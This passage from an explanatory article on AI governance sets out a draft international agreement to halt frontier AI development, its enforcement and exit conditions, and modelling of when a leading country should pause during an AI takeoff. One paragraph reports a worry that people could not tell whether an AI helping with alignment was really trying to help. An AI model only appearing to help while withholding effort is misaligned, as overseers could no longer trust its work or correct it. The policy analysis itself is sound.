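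The draft also bans research into better methods, though it calls such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to train an AI of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a company could train it without asking anyone. Without the ban, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. The ban would also reduce the overhang, since companies would not have a store of untried methods to use when the pause ends. The draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers to enforce the ban, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

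The halt would end once certain conditions were met, which might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single project, monitored by the whole world, would then develop AI cautiously, so no race would restart. The plan is vulnerable because the conditions might take decades to meet, and the agreement has to last until then.

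Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement might fail. A country could stay outside it or run a covert programme. Leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of such a programme succeeding against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Cancelling it would be the hurried, distrustful restart that the AI Futures Project wants to avoid. The draft agreement also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke it might advance quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories would make this take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues thought that requiring it would make the agreement politically harder to achieve.

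In their reply to the AI Futures Project, Scher and colleagues object to Plan A's reliance on AI at the level of top human experts to help solve alignment. They fear that early systems of this kind will not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that systems capable enough will be too dangerous to build. They also warn that people might be unable to tell whether the AI was really trying to help. They allow that the approach might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

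The institute and the AI Futures Project largely agree that a pause that ends too early could still be better than none. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might be too short but could still reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race. The Plan A writer who prefers that plan to a full stop thinks three years of Plan S would be better than no pause, even if the agreement then collapsed. Neither offers a calculation, and both think the present race is very dangerous, which puts them near the top row of the table on collapse.

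### Should a pause wait until the danger is close?

A leader that pauses alone can use up its lead only once. If it pauses too early, it spends its lead studying weak systems and has none left when dangerous ones arrive. This is the reasoning behind the "surgical" pause from the 2023 debate.

Gan's results support this up to a point. In the main case, the best moment for a leader to pause is the very start of the takeoff period, when AI fully automates coding. The model doesn't cover earlier pauses, so it can't be used to judge whether they would be better or worse. But it does show the danger of waiting much longer. By halfway up the capability scale, an uninterrupted takeoff has run a quarter of its total hazard, which amounts to a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. That is already more than the 20 percent risk a leader with no rival could have faced over the whole takeoff period by pausing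 at the start, and research during a later pause can't undo it.

With a slower takeoff, the best time to pause is later. In a 36-month takeoff, a leader facing one follower does best to pause after 14.8 months, which leaves a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. Waiting would also make more sense if nearly all the danger came at the very end, or if researchers learned far more from advanced systems than from earlier ones, but Gan assumes neither.

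Scher and colleagues object that nobody can time a pause so finely, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They want governments to stop early, even at the risk of stopping too soon. Once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to use, banning further training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to control how people run the model, which would be much more intrusive. By then, more chips would have spread around the world, and governments that had grasped the military importance of AI might have built secret data centres.

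The length of the lead is nearly as uncertain as when the danger will come. The main case assumes the leader can pause for 12 months, but seven to nine months looked more likely for the United States and China. Under the same equations, an eight-month pause at the start would leave the risk from the leader's own AI at about 34 percent instead of 20 percent. A leader that relied on the optimistic 12-month figure and paused for the full year would probably lose first place in the last few months, and might restart in a panic.

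A mutual pause does not use up the lead in this way, so there is less reason to delay the pause until the last moment. But negotiations could take years, and governments that waited until the danger was obvious to begin them might not finish in time. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in stages, starting with measures that let countries see more of one another's AI work. Governments could take those first steps without deciding when to pause, and would then need less time to arrange a pause.
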